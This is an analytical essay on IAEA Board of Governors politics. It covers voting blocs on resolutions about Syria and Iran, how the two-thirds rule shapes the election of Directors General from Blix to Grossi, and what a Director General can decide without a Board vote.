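The US ambassador, Glyn Davies, told reporters that the result was nearly three to one. Critics pointed out that fewer than half the Board had voted for the resolution. Both were right, since it received 74 per cent of the votes cast but had the support of only 49 per cent of the Board. It would also have passed under a two-thirds rule. If all eleven abstainers had voted no, however, the vote would have tied 17–17 and the resolution would have failed.

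*IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that several diplomats from countries that abstained said the case for referral was too weak. They objected that the agency's finding was only "very likely" and relied partly on intelligence from other governments. One diplomat added that if there had ever been a threat, the Israelis had destroyed it. Russia, which voted no, made the same argument. Other delegates disliked the timing, because European governments were also asking the Security Council to condemn Syria for attacking protesters. One ambassador suspected that the resolution was really about regime change.

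The sponsors answered that the credibility of inspections was at stake. They had the stronger argument about certainty, because Syria had withheld access that might have settled the matter, and a Board that waited for proof in such cases would reward obstruction. But the agency had not used its strongest tool, a "special inspection", which lets it demand access beyond routine visits. Two former heads of its inspections department, Olli Heinonen and Bruno Pellaud, thought the case would have been stronger if the agency had asked for one, and Pellaud said a Syrian refusal would have given the referral much more substance.

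Sponsors of a draft resolution don't always take it to a vote. They may withdraw it at any time before voting begins, although any other governor can then reintroduce it. More often, they use the threat of a resolution to win concessions. In September 2021, Western governments dropped a planned rebuke of Iran after it agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited the Director General to Tehran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. In November 2024, Iran offered to cap its stock of near-weapons-grade uranium if Western governments dropped another draft, but they judged the offer insincere and went ahead, as The News' *IAEA board adopts resolution urging Iran’s immediate cooperation* reports.

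### How firm the blocs are

Because the Board's membership didn't change between December 2010 and June 2011, the fuel bank and Syria votes can be compared directly.

| Fuel bank, December 2010 | Yes on Syria, June 2011 | Abstained on Syria | No on Syria | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (28) | The 13 sponsors, Cameroon, Japan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Chile, India, Jordan, Kenya, Niger, Peru, Ukraine | Azerbaijan, China, Russia | Mongolia |
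| Abstained (6) | – | Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Tunisia | Ecuador, Venezuela | – |
| Absent (1) | – | – | Pakistan | – |

The Western states and their Asian allies held together both times, as they usually do, though not always willingly. In June 2024 the Biden administration joined the Europeans in censuring Iran despite fearing that this would backfire, according to Al-Monitor (2024). More recently the United States broke with its allies and voted with Russia, China and Niger against a Canadian and Dutch resolution on attacks on Ukraine's power grid, Particle.news' *IAEA Board Censures Grid Strikes as Nuclear Safety Threat* reports. The resolution still passed, by 20 votes to 4 with 10 abstentions.

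Russia and China have sometimes supported Western resolutions. Both voted to report Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 (Iran Watch, *IAEA: Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2006) and backed a censure in 2009 (Reuters, 2009). But in June 2022 they were the only two members to vote against a resolution on Iran, which 30 others supported (Asharq Al-Awsat, *IAEA Board Passes Resolution Chiding Iran on Uranium Trace*). Losing a Board vote matters little to them when the next step is the Security Council, where, unlike on the Board, they have vetoes.

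Most developing countries on the Board belong to the Group of 77, the Non-Aligned Movement or both. The movement, which had 118 members in 2010, began organising in Vienna only in 2003. Hibbs (2010), in *Ten Lessons from September's IAEA Diplomacy*, reported that the movement wanted the agency to do less on verification and security and more on technical cooperation. Iran knew the subject and came to meetings well prepared, which gave it unusual influence in the movement.

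Hibbs doubted that this influence would carry over into Board votes. Of the seven non-aligned states that had just won seats, six wanted nuclear power and needed the advanced states' help to get it, and the seventh exported uranium. The movement cannot make its members vote in line with its group statements. The Syria vote supported Hibbs's view. Of the seven, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates voted yes, Chile, Jordan, Niger and Tunisia abstained, and only Ecuador voted no.

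India, Brazil and South Africa are the most closely watched of the uncommitted states. India voted against Iran in 2005 and 2006, then abstained on Syria in 2011 and on Iran in 2022. Brazil supported the 2006 referral of Iran, while South Africa abstained. Gulf states have their own interests. The United Arab Emirates gave money to the fuel bank and voted for it. It also voted for the Syria resolution, and its nuclear power programme depended on several of that resolution's sponsors.

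Governments therefore lobby the capitals as well as the ambassadors in Vienna. Before the November 2024 vote, Iran's foreign minister phoned his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, according to Iran International. Of the six, only Burkina Faso voted no. Rauf says that one government, under severe outside pressure, recalled and dismissed its diplomat who was chairing the Board, because its delegation had abstained on a safeguards resolution when it was expected to vote yes. *Safeguards, Strategic Behavior, and Great Power Competition*, by Rotte, Alberty and colleagues (2026), concludes from the cases of Iran, South Korea, Egypt and Libya that alliance politics may make the agency a less effective watchdog.

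Abstaining is the obvious choice for a government under pressure from both sides, because it lets a resolution pass without that government voting for it. Sponsors leave abstentions out when they count dissent, as Davies did. Iran's mission treated them as a sign of weakness in June 2026, when it dismissed a result of 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions as a "shaky vote", according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*. In nine votes on Iran between 2005 and 2026, no more than three members voted no, while abstentions ranged from three to twelve. The number of abstentions is therefore a better measure than the number of no votes of how much support the sponsors have lost.

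### More votes, behind closed doors

Fyhr writes that governments have increasingly challenged the Vienna spirit in recent years and that the Board votes more often, but gives no count. The Iran resolutions also suggest that votes have become more frequent. The November 2009 resolution was the Board's first on Iran in almost four years, while in 2026 the Board voted on Iran in both June and September. The Board has also voted on Ukraine since 2022. Most of its routine work is still approved by consensus, so consensus seems to have broken down on only a few subjects.

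Complaints about a divided Board predate the recent run of votes. *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (2012), from the Canadian research institute CIGI, found that the politicisation of the governing bodies had "increased alarmingly". Rauf traces this politicisation to the disputes over Iraq and then Iran in the early 2000s. He thinks a Board with some 20 members on one side and 15 opposing or abstaining "makes a mockery" of the system. This seems too strong, since the founders chose majority voting and only two members had voted no on Iran three months before he wrote.

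Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because the Board meets in private unless it decides otherwise. Governors normally vote by a show of hands, and the rules require a record of each governor's vote only when someone requests a roll call. Reporters usually get the count from diplomats. In September 2026, diplomats who would not be named told them that 23 members had voted in favour, 3 had voted against, 8 had abstained, and one had not voted because it was behind on its dues (CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*).

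The secrecy is far from complete. The IAEA itself announced the result of a vote on Iran in June 2020, 25 to 2 with 7 abstentions, though the announcement didn't list each country's vote. Governments also sometimes choose to publish their own speeches, as India did the day after the fuel bank vote and the United States did for the whole November 2020 meeting. Horner had to rely on press reports and interviews with diplomats for his country-by-country list of the fuel bank votes.

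## How the Director General is chosen

The Statute doesn't specify how the Board and the General Conference should vote on a Director General. Rule 36 of the Board's own procedures requires a candidate to win a two-thirds majority on the Board. Changing that rule also takes a two-thirds majority, so a minority large enough to block a candidate can also block a change to the rule.

### From nomination to approval

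The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) sets out the timetable the Board adopted in June 1991. In September of the year before the appointment, the chair of the Board writes to all members to tell them when the current term ends and whether the Director General wants another. A Director General who does is a candidate without needing a nomination. Governments send in nominations early the next year, the chair looks for someone everybody can accept, and the Board makes its choice in June, in time for the September Conference. The Board didn't fix a balloting method in 1991 because it planned to agree on one only if consensus failed.

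It has since worked out the ballots in detail. Rauf (2019), in *The IAEA*, describes the version that the Board adopted that year. Any member state may nominate one or more candidates, who need not be its own nationals. The candidates may address an open meeting, and the chair may hold straw polls, which bind nobody. If there is still no consensus, the governors vote by secret ballot in a closed session:

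1. They vote on all the candidates. Anyone with two-thirds wins. Otherwise the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and they vote again.
2. Once two candidates remain, the governors hold up to three more ballots.
3. If neither gets two-thirds, a simple majority picks a "leading candidate". The governors then vote yes or no on that person alone, or abstain.
4. If the leading candidate fails, they vote on the other in the same way.
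5. If both fail, the chair calls for new nominations. The defeated candidates may stand again.

The Board then appoints the winner by acclamation in an open meeting, unless it wants another secret ballot. Approval by the General Conference takes only a simple majority, according to World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009), and is normally a formality. In 1961, however, the IAEA recorded delegates arguing over whether the Swedish scientist Sigvard Eklund was the only possible candidate.

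In the closed session, governors drop paper ballots into a wooden box one at a time while two lawyers witness the vote, according to Mining Weekly's *The secretive election of the world’s top nuclear peacekeeper*. The Board publishes no minimum qualifications for the job, unlike the World Health Organization or the International Monetary Fund. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, compared the governors to cardinals who "don't like to be hemmed in" by objective criteria. Rauf complains that a mid-level applicant to the Secretariat faces a more rigorous selection than the Director General does.

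### Twelve votes can block anyone

Abstentions don't count, so a candidate needs at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. If all 35 governors vote yes or no, the candidate needs 24 yes votes. Twelve governors can block any candidate by voting no, because the remaining 23 votes are one too few.

The effect of an abstention also depends on which side it comes from. A candidate with 23 votes for and 12 against falls short of two-thirds. If one supporter abstains, the candidate still fails, 22 to 12. But if one opponent abstains, the candidate wins 23 to 11, because 23 is the minimum needed for two-thirds of 34 votes.

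In 1991 the Philippine governor told the Board that it had "no official veto" but that its designated members could in practice prevent any major decision. They do have the numbers, since there are thirteen designated seats and twelve votes are enough to block. But those members include India, Argentina, Russia and the United States, which seldom want the same candidate. Any twelve developing countries could also block a decision, though even a powerful government cannot do so alone.

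### The compromises of 1981 and 1997

The first Director General, the American Sterling Cole, served one term. Because of the Cold War, a neutral country was the obvious place to look for his successor, and Sigvard Eklund of Sweden held the post for the next twenty years. By the time he left in 1981, most member states were developing countries, and they wanted a Director General from one of their own.

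In the usual account of that year's contest, a candidate from a developing country and a West German blocked each other until governments settled on Hans Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister. According to the IAEA's *Hans Blix appointed Director General*, the Board chose him by acclamation on 26 September, and the Conference approved him the same day, at its final session. The decision is normally due in June, so such a long delay fits the usual account.

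When the General Conference approved Blix's appointment, its resolution, *Appointment of the Director General* (IAEA, 1981), noted that every Director General had come from a developed area and urged the Board to give due regard to candidates from elsewhere. The Conference made similar recommendations in 1985 and 1989, when Blix was reappointed.

By 1990 the Philippines wanted a limit of two terms. In February 1991 its governor, Laviña, told the Board that the Agency's three Directors General had come from only two countries, and argued that the post should rotate among regions, as he said it did elsewhere in the UN system. Saudi Arabia and Cameroon were sympathetic. Poland replied that similar organisations didn't usually apply geographical distribution to their highest posts, and saw no reason to stop someone from serving several terms. France opposed any limit. Nigeria hoped for a Director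 General from a developing country but thought rigid rules undesirable. The Board adopted the timetable without requiring rotation or limiting terms.

Developing countries finally got the post in 1997 with Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt, who reportedly became a candidate after another Egyptian had failed. The Board chose him unanimously that June, according to the IAEA. ElBaradei had worked for the agency since 1984, most recently as an Assistant Director General, so Western governments already knew him well, which presumably made him easier for them to accept.

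### The United States against a third term

ElBaradei disagreed publicly with the United States over Iraq, and in 2005 it tried to deny him a third term. To block him on the Board, it needed eleven other governments to vote with it. It failed to find them, and the Board reappointed him that year. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, the United States had blocked a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996 with its veto alone.

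The United States was determined to block a third term for ElBaradei in 2005, but it failed. Three years earlier, under American pressure, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had removed its head, José Bustani. Rauf, who worked in ElBaradei's office, calls the effort against ElBaradei "political machinations" and thinks the Nobel Peace Prize that ElBaradei and the agency won later in 2005 vindicated him. The prize doesn't settle whether a third term was wise, but the episode shows how little one powerful government can do when it has no alternative candidate that others want.

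### How one abstention elected Amano

The 2009 contest was the hardest fought, and leaked American cables describe it in unusual detail. After ElBaradei declined a fourth term, Japan nominated its governor, Yukiya Amano, and South Africa nominated its own, Abdul Samad Minty. Damianova's *Nuclear watchdog elects Japanese diplomat as its leader* described a competition between Western states, which wanted the agency to concentrate on stopping the spread of weapons, and developing countries more interested in disarmament and access to nuclear technology.

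Amano and Minty both addressed the Board in early March. According to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/March Board* (2009), Amano presented himself as a good manager, while Minty was more visionary and more open to a political role for the Director General. Egypt called the Board divided on every issue and asked how they would handle it. Amano said that different priorities were a "fact of life" and that he was a good listener. Minty said the Director General couldn't minimise such differences but should promote dialogue. The American diplomats doubted that either speech had changed any votes.

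The voting took two days in March and one in July.

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | First ballot | Amano 21, Minty 14 |
| 26 March | Second and third ballots | Amano 20, Minty 15 each time |
| 27 March | Choice of leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 |
| 27 March | Amano alone | 22 yes, 12 no, 1 abstention |
| 27 March | Minty alone | 15 yes, 19 no, 1 abstention |
| 9 June | Straw poll of five candidates | Amano 20, Minty 11, Echávarri 4, Petrič 0, Poncelet 0 |
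| 2 July | Three candidates | Amano 20, Minty 10, Echávarri 5 |
| 2 July | Three ballots on the last two | Amano 23, Minty 12 each time |
| 2 July | Choice of leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 |
| 2 July | Amano alone | 23 yes, 11 no, 1 abstention |

On the night of 26 March, Japan lobbied hard, and its prime minister, Taro Aso, telephoned Brazil's President Lula to ask him to abstain. Aso evidently knew that an abstention by one of Minty's supporters would be enough to elect Amano. Brazil refused. Japan had firm pledges from about 24 governments, but it had received roughly as many before the first day's ballots, and Amano concluded that "some are lying", according to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009).

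On 27 March one of Amano's supporters apparently abstained in the vote on him alone. This did not change the outcome, because Minty's twelve supporters held firm. The chair then cleared the list of candidates and asked for new nominations within four weeks. Ghana's representative suggested that 23 votes were close enough to consensus, but the rules did not allow this.

Minty thanked the African Union and regretted that governments that advocated change in their relations with the developing world hadn't supported him. His deputy privately warned American diplomats of consequences in other forums, including on nuclear fuel supply. South Africa did vote against Russia's fuel bank that November, but it had other reasons.

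Three Europeans then joined the race: Luis Echávarri of Spain, Ernest Petrič of Slovenia and Jean-Pol Poncelet of Belgium. Petrič and Poncelet got no votes in the June straw poll (IAEA, 2009). Echávarri was eliminated in the first ballot on 2 July. In *IAEA/DG Race* (2009), the US Mission in Vienna guessed that his five votes had come from Spain, Russia, Germany, Romania and one other EU country. It thought that Russia and Spain then switched to Minty to block Amano, while the other three moved to Amano. That would explain the 23 to 12 result, but nobody can confirm it because the ballots were secret.

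In the last vote, one of Minty's supporters abstained, which reduced the opposition from twelve votes to eleven. Amano's 23 votes, which had fallen short in three earlier ballots that day, were now enough because, as World Nuclear News explains, the abstention lowered the number required from 24 to 23. An abstention by one of Amano's own supporters would also have lowered the requirement to 23, but it would have left him with only 22 votes. The Board appointed him by acclamation the next day.

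Amano's supporters had worried that someone would challenge such a narrow result. Japan's ambassador-designate argued that a candidate couldn't have got 23 votes without support from developing countries, and Ghana's vote for Amano in March supports his argument. But this doesn't mean that Amano had united the Board. Its vote was practically the same three months later, after new nominations and a good deal of pressure.

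### Grossi's late majority

Amano died in office on 18 July 2019, so the Board had to replace him at short notice. It set a deadline of 5 September for nominations and hoped to appoint a successor in October. Cornel Feruta of Romania, the acting head, stood against Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and a former assistant director general. Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, who ran the nuclear test-ban organisation, and Marta Žiaková, Slovakia's nuclear regulator, also stood.

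| Vote in October 2019 | Grossi | Feruta | Zerbo | Žiaková |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First straw poll | 15 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Second straw poll | 15 | 14 | 5 | – |
| First ballot | 15 | 14 | 5 | – |
| Second ballot | 16 | 17 | – | – |
| Third ballot | 20 | 14 | – | – |
| Fourth ballot | 24 | 10 | – | – |

Feruta was ahead when only two candidates remained (IAEA, 2019). Grossi reached two-thirds on 29 October, in the last ballot before the Board would have had to vote on each man separately. One governor abstained (Webb and Kimball, *Argentine Selected to Lead IAEA*, 2019), so 23 votes would have been enough. The Board appointed Grossi by acclamation on 30 October. The Conference approved his four-year term, starting on 3 December, at a special session on 2 December (IAEA, *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General*, 2019).

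The contest didn't divide the Board along the lines of 2009. Grossi came from a developing country but had support from both the United States and Brazil, according to IDN (2019). The US energy secretary, Rick Perry, had called him a good fit for the job and urged other governments not to "drag this out". Grossi was also the only candidate to stress internal reform in his public remarks, according to Webb and Kimball. Any of this may have helped him gain eight votes between the second ballot and the fourth. Or some governments may have wanted to avoid another deadlock while the post was empty.

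### What wins votes

Large funders can campaign in more capitals and offer more. In 2009, Japan's campaign reached 20 Board members in a single night. That year the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which audits UN bodies, reported allegations from across the UN system that candidates or their governments had offered gifts, jobs, contracts or extra contributions in return for votes. The report named no IAEA candidate, so it gives reason for caution but is not evidence against any winner. Rauf says that the IAEA's process may have become vulnerable to vote swapping between organisations and even to government loans.

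He objects especially to the separate votes on the "leading" and "second" candidates, because they prolong the process and give governments another chance to buy the last few votes. He would either hold a final ballot immediately or start again. The 2009 figures partly support him, since Amano gained three votes overnight in March. But the chair adjourned that year partly so that delegations could seek new instructions, which governors need when their preferred candidate has lost. An immediate ballot would prevent some deals but cause more deadlocks.

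The United States supported the last two winners but lost in 2005. Russia apparently voted to block Amano in July 2009 and also lost. Experience in Vienna may matter almost as much as a powerful sponsor. ElBaradei and Grossi had held senior posts in the Secretariat, and Amano had chaired the Board.

### Reappointments without a limit

A sitting Director General is hard to replace. Since 1961 the Board has made five first appointments and twelve reappointments. Eklund was reappointed four times, Blix three times, ElBaradei twice (in 2001 and 2005) and Amano twice (in 2013 and 2017). World Nuclear News' *Argentina nominates Grossi for UN Secretary General role* mentions that Grossi began a second term in 2023 without a contest. The timetable helps incumbents because the chair asks them whether they want to continue before inviting other candidates.

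The Statute doesn't limit how many terms a Director General may serve. The two sides of the argument over a limit have switched positions since 1991, when developing countries wanted one and France rejected it. In March 2009 the European Union, the United States and several allies asked for a limit, and the EU noted that every UN specialised agency except the International Labour Organization had adopted one. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted to consider a limit together with other questions, such as who gets the senior posts. Russia opposed a limit outright, arguing that the agency had benefited from experienced leaders. Neither side was probably acting on principle alone, since the Director General was a Swede in 1991 and an Egyptian who had quarrelled with Washington in 2009.

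Amano promised the Board in 2009 that he wouldn't seek a third term. He broke that promise in 2017 and got a third term, and according to Rauf the Board didn't object. In 2012 the Joint Inspection Unit had recommended a formal limit of two terms, and Rauf thinks the Board and the Conference could adopt one as policy without amending the Statute.

A two-term limit would give more regions a turn. It might also make a second-term Director General more independent, because anyone hoping for another term has good reason not to offend twelve members of the Board. But the agency would lose some capable people after eight years.

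### Does two-thirds produce moderates?

In theory, the process should produce a compromise candidate, because each camp can block the other's favourite. The choices of Blix and ElBaradei fit this theory, but the choice of Amano doesn't, because he was the Western candidate from the beginning and beat three Europeans who might have served as compromises.

The order of voting helps explain this. A candidate who was every governor's second choice would be acceptable to the whole Board but would get no votes in the first ballot and be eliminated, because the rules remove the candidate with the fewest committed supporters rather than the one with the most opponents. A compromise candidate has the best chance when the favourites are deadlocked and governments agree on somebody new outside the ballots, as they seem to have done in 1981.

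After the March 2009 deadlock, the US Mission in Vienna also suggested that a Latin American from a Group of 77 country might bridge the divide if Western governments supported the candidate. No such candidate stood that year, but the description closely fits Grossi, who was chosen ten years later.

A Director General elected with broad support may not be seen as moderate by everyone later. The whole Board supported ElBaradei in 1997, but the United States opposed him by 2005. A third of the Board opposed Amano for most of 2009, yet he won two further terms. The two-thirds rule does seem to keep out candidates whom a large camp firmly refuses to accept, such as Minty, who never got more than 15 votes. But there have been only five contests since 1981, one of them without a serious rival, which is too few to claim much more for the rule.

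### The term that begins in December 2027

Grossi's second term ends on 2 December 2027, and nothing in the Statute prevents a third. Under the 1991 timetable, nominations are due early in 2027 and the Board should choose the next Director General in June. Grossi has stayed in his post while campaigning to become UN Secretary-General, a job that starts in January 2027, according to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026). If he left early, the Board would have to choose a successor quickly, as it did in 2019, when it took about three and a half months to replace Amano.

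If the decision came in June 2027, the Board that took office in September 2026 would make it. Sixteen of its members are Western states or their close partners, counting Japan, Australia, New Zealand and three EU members from Eastern Europe. Seventeen are Latin American, African or other Asian states, and the last two are Russia and China. Electing a candidate takes 24 votes if every member votes. Neither large group would reach 24 even with both Russia and China, but each has more than the twelve votes needed to block a candidate. A candidate with every Western vote would still need eight more, or fewer if some opponents abstained.

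## What a Director General can do alone

Two-thirds of the Board must agree on a Director General, but the Board never votes on much of what he does. He works under its authority, so the governors could in principle instruct him on almost anything. They seldom do, because governments that disagree about Iran or Ukraine also disagree about what to tell him to do.

### Decisions that need no vote

| Power | What he decides | What limits him |
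|---|---|---|
| Reports | When to send them, what to include and how strongly to word it | The Board can request a report, and he must pass on any inspectors' report of non-compliance |
| Open questions | Whether a state's explanation is good enough to close an issue | The Board may take a different view |
| Special inspections | Whether to demand access beyond routine visits | The state can refuse, and only the Board can then declare access essential and urgent |
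| Deals with governments | Practical arrangements under an existing safeguards agreement | A new safeguards agreement needs the Board's approval |
| Senior posts | Whom to appoint as deputies | Staff regulations, and governments' expectations about who gets what |
| Public statements | What to say, and when | Confidentiality of what inspectors learn |

A Director General has demanded a special inspection against a state's wishes only once, in 1993, when Hans Blix sought access to two sites in North Korea. Neither Mohamed ElBaradei nor Yukiya Amano asked for one in Syria, and nobody voted on that decision either.

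A Director General can also act quickly in an emergency. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Rafael Grossi withdrew all the agency's inspectors from Iran. That September, he told the Board that he had made the decision himself (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

The Board's role in senior appointments is less clear. On 16 November 2026 Grossi circulated the name of Alexey Ferapontov, a Russian regulator sanctioned by Ukraine, to the Board's 35 members. Digges reports that a Russian diplomat confirmed within five days that Grossi had approved the appointment. *Гросси объяснил, почему хочет назначить Ферапонтова своим заместителем*, from the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, describes Grossi as asking the Board to confirm the choice. The Statute requires no such confirmation, and Grossi went ahead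 despite objections from Ukraine and the European Union.

### How wording shapes the Board's choices

The Board has no inspectors or laboratories of its own. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that inspectors can't rule out the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. It makes that finding from information the Director General gives it. If he writes that he can give no assurance about a country's programme, the Board already has most of what it needs to make the finding. If he writes that a question is "no longer outstanding", governments that want to censure the country lose one of their grounds for doing so.

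ElBaradei's November 2003 report on Iran shows how much one sentence can matter. He described 18 years of concealed nuclear work and many breaches of Iran's safeguards agreement, but said there was no evidence so far linking this work to a weapons programme. John Bolton, then a senior US State Department official, called that conclusion impossible to believe. The Board deplored Iran's conduct but waited until 2005 to find it in non-compliance.

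The delay had other causes besides ElBaradei's sentence. The E3 (France, Germany and the United Kingdom) had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and didn't want to endanger the arrangement. ElBaradei had also written that he could not yet conclude that the programme was peaceful. But a government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could quote the "no evidence" sentence and leave out the rest.

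A stronger phrase can also cause trouble. In 2011 Amano reported that a building destroyed in Syria was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The Board referred Syria to the Security Council, but several governments abstained because they found "very likely" too weak.

### ElBaradei on Iraq and Iran

The Security Council had sent inspectors back to Iraq in November 2002, so ElBaradei reported to it directly rather than through the Board. On 7 March 2003 he told the Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States maintained that Iraq had wanted its aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, which he thought unlikely. After three months of inspections, he had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

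Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks after the speech. American search teams later found no revived nuclear programme, which showed that ElBaradei had been right. He had spoken publicly when it was very inconvenient for the United States, the agency's largest contributor. He could not stop the war, but he made it harder for Washington to claim that inspectors supported its case.

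He took a bigger risk in August 2007, when his officials agreed a "work plan" with Iran. The plan listed the agency's remaining questions about Iran's past activities, on subjects such as centrifuges, plutonium experiments and a uranium mine, and set out an order for dealing with them. In return, Iran got a statement that no other issues remained, and the prospect of routine inspections once it had answered the questions.

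The Security Council had by then ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. American and European officials complained that ElBaradei was letting Iran talk about its past while it kept enriching, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice objected that diplomacy was not the agency's business. ElBaradei wanted answers about that past, and he was open about also wanting to prevent another war.

By February 2008 ElBaradei could report that most of the questions were no longer outstanding. The exception was the most serious question, which concerned documents from other governments that appeared to describe Iranian work on explosives and a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries and considered its side of the plan complete. He kept the issue open, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that he had simply let Iran off. But the plan had allowed Iran to settle the easier questions first and then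 stop.

### The same evidence under two Directors General

In 2009 French and Israeli officials accused ElBaradei of holding back his staff's analysis of those documents. News agencies soon obtained parts of a draft in which agency experts judged that Iran knew enough to design a workable bomb. ElBaradei called the accusation politically motivated and baseless. He didn't think the agency could vouch for the documents, and after Iraq he had good reason to be wary of intelligence supplied by governments.

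ElBaradei decided that his reports would not contain the experts' full assessment, and the Board never voted on that decision. "Shielded" is still too strong a word, because his head of inspections, Olli Heinonen, had briefed member states on the material in some detail in February 2008.

Amano, who had more information than ElBaradei, decided the other way, and in November 2011 he attached a detailed annex to his quarterly report on Iran. It covered twelve kinds of work relevant to a bomb, from detonators to fitting a warhead into a missile. More than ten governments had contributed information, which he judged credible overall. He wrote that Iran had pursued this work in a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some of it might still be going on.

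Russia and China had urged him not to publish. Afterwards the Russian foreign ministry accused him of giving known facts a political slant. Ten days after the annex appeared, the Board passed a resolution expressing deep concern, and the United States and Britain soon announced new financial sanctions.

Amano's critics could already cite an American cable from October 2009, which WikiLeaks released a year later. In it, diplomats in Vienna reported after a conversation with Amano, who had not yet taken office, that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. The diplomats had an interest in telling Washington that their candidate was a success, but they were summarising what he had told them, so Iran had some reason to be suspicious.

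A sympathetic Director General can still be correct. In 2015, after Iran had answered more questions, Amano concluded in his final assessment that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and continued some activities later. He found no credible sign of such activities after 2009. These findings largely support the annex's account of the past, but not its suggestion that work might be continuing in 2011. That suggestion was the part of the annex most useful to governments that wanted sanctions.

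Amano did not always give Washington what it wanted, either. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, he continued to report that Iran was complying with it. When Israel's prime minister publicly urged him to inspect a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, he replied that the agency took nobody's intelligence at face value. Inspectors went there several months later and found traces of uranium.

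### Grossi's stop-gap deals with Iran

Grossi has used his freedom mainly to negotiate. Three times he has gone to Iranian leaders to save some of the inspections that Iran was cutting back.

| Deal | What Iran agreed | What it delivered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran, February 2021 | Cameras would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings until sanctions ended | Filming continued, and a follow-up deal in September let inspectors service most cameras | Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022, after a critical Board resolution, and kept the recordings |
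| Tehran, March 2023 | More monitoring, and help in explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites | Some cameras and enrichment monitors, and enough answers to close questions about one of three sites | It stalled within months, and in September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors |
| Cairo, September 2025 | Procedures for resuming inspections after the June war | By November, inspectors had made about a dozen visits since the war, all to undamaged sites | Iran declared it void in November 2025, after another Board resolution |

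Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the 2021 deal was meant to let the agency use recordings to reconstruct what had happened in the meantime if the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force, which it never did. Two and a half years later Grossi said the agency was still "far" from an agreement on the cameras and old recordings, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Criticizes Western Powers for Lack of Support to Iran's Mission*. He also told the Board that Iran had made no progress since June in honouring the 2023 deal, and he still had no credible explanation for uranium at Turquzabad and another site, Varamin.

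At the same meeting he made a rare complaint that Western governments had lost interest. The United States was arranging a prisoner exchange with Iran and wanted to avoid a dispute on the Board. A Director General can make a deal with Iran on his own, but he needs governments to impose consequences if Iran ignores it.

The Cairo deal raised a legal problem too. Iran's parliament had passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The day before he signed the deal, Grossi told the Board that such a law could not alter Iran's safeguards agreement, which was still in force, but that he was ready to consider Iran's concerns within it. Inspectors had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost three months, and the check was overdue by the agency's own standards. After signing, he told the Board that the new procedures covered every Iranian facility, but Iran's foreign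 minister said they gave inspectors no immediate access beyond the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors never saw the enriched uranium under the deal.

Critics can fairly object that Iran was repeatedly bargaining with access it already owed the agency. The dates support them, since all three deals and the follow-up of September 2021 came shortly before or during a Board meeting, when Iran had most to gain from looking cooperative. In March and September 2021, Western governments dropped planned resolutions. By negotiating alone, Grossi was in effect also influencing what the Board would do.

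His best defence is that inspectors can't force their way into a nuclear site. The 2023 deal restored some equipment and settled some questions, and refusing to negotiate would have restored nothing. The 2021 deal is harder to defend in hindsight, because its value depended almost entirely on recordings that the agency never received.

### Iran's and Russia's case against Grossi

Iran's most serious accusation is that the report Grossi sent to the Board on 31 May 2025 was biased. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. When Grossi then said in interviews that he had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman replied that this came too late and that Grossi had obscured the truth in the report. Russia's foreign ministry argued that Western governments had pushed the agency's leadership into writing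 it.

Grossi answered that the report contained little that was new and that nobody could seriously believe it had caused a war. The Board, not Grossi, had chosen the subject when it asked for a comprehensive assessment the previous November. He also wrote in the report that the agency had no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared structured weapons programme. He did not conceal this finding, though Iran can complain that it got little attention next to a long account of its past work.

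Other critics think Grossi is too soft on Russia. Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, told Digges that the agency had adopted "practical non-intervention" when Russian troops seized Ukrainian nuclear sites. Grossi could be too accommodating both to Russia over Ukraine and to the West over Iran, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that he is impartial, and each complaint has to be assessed separately.

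### Running for UN Secretary-General

Grossi has spent 2026 campaigning to become UN Secretary-General while still serving as Director General. A candidate needs nine votes in the fifteen-member Security Council and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, all of which also sit on the IAEA Board. The United States has bombed Iranian sites that Grossi's staff inspect, and Russia occupies a Ukrainian nuclear plant where others on his staff are stationed.

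When the UN invited nominations for Secretary-General in November 2025, it asked candidates who already worked in the UN system to consider suspending that work during the campaign. The reason is that a serving Director General can do favours for governments whose votes he needs, or avoid offending them, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether he has.

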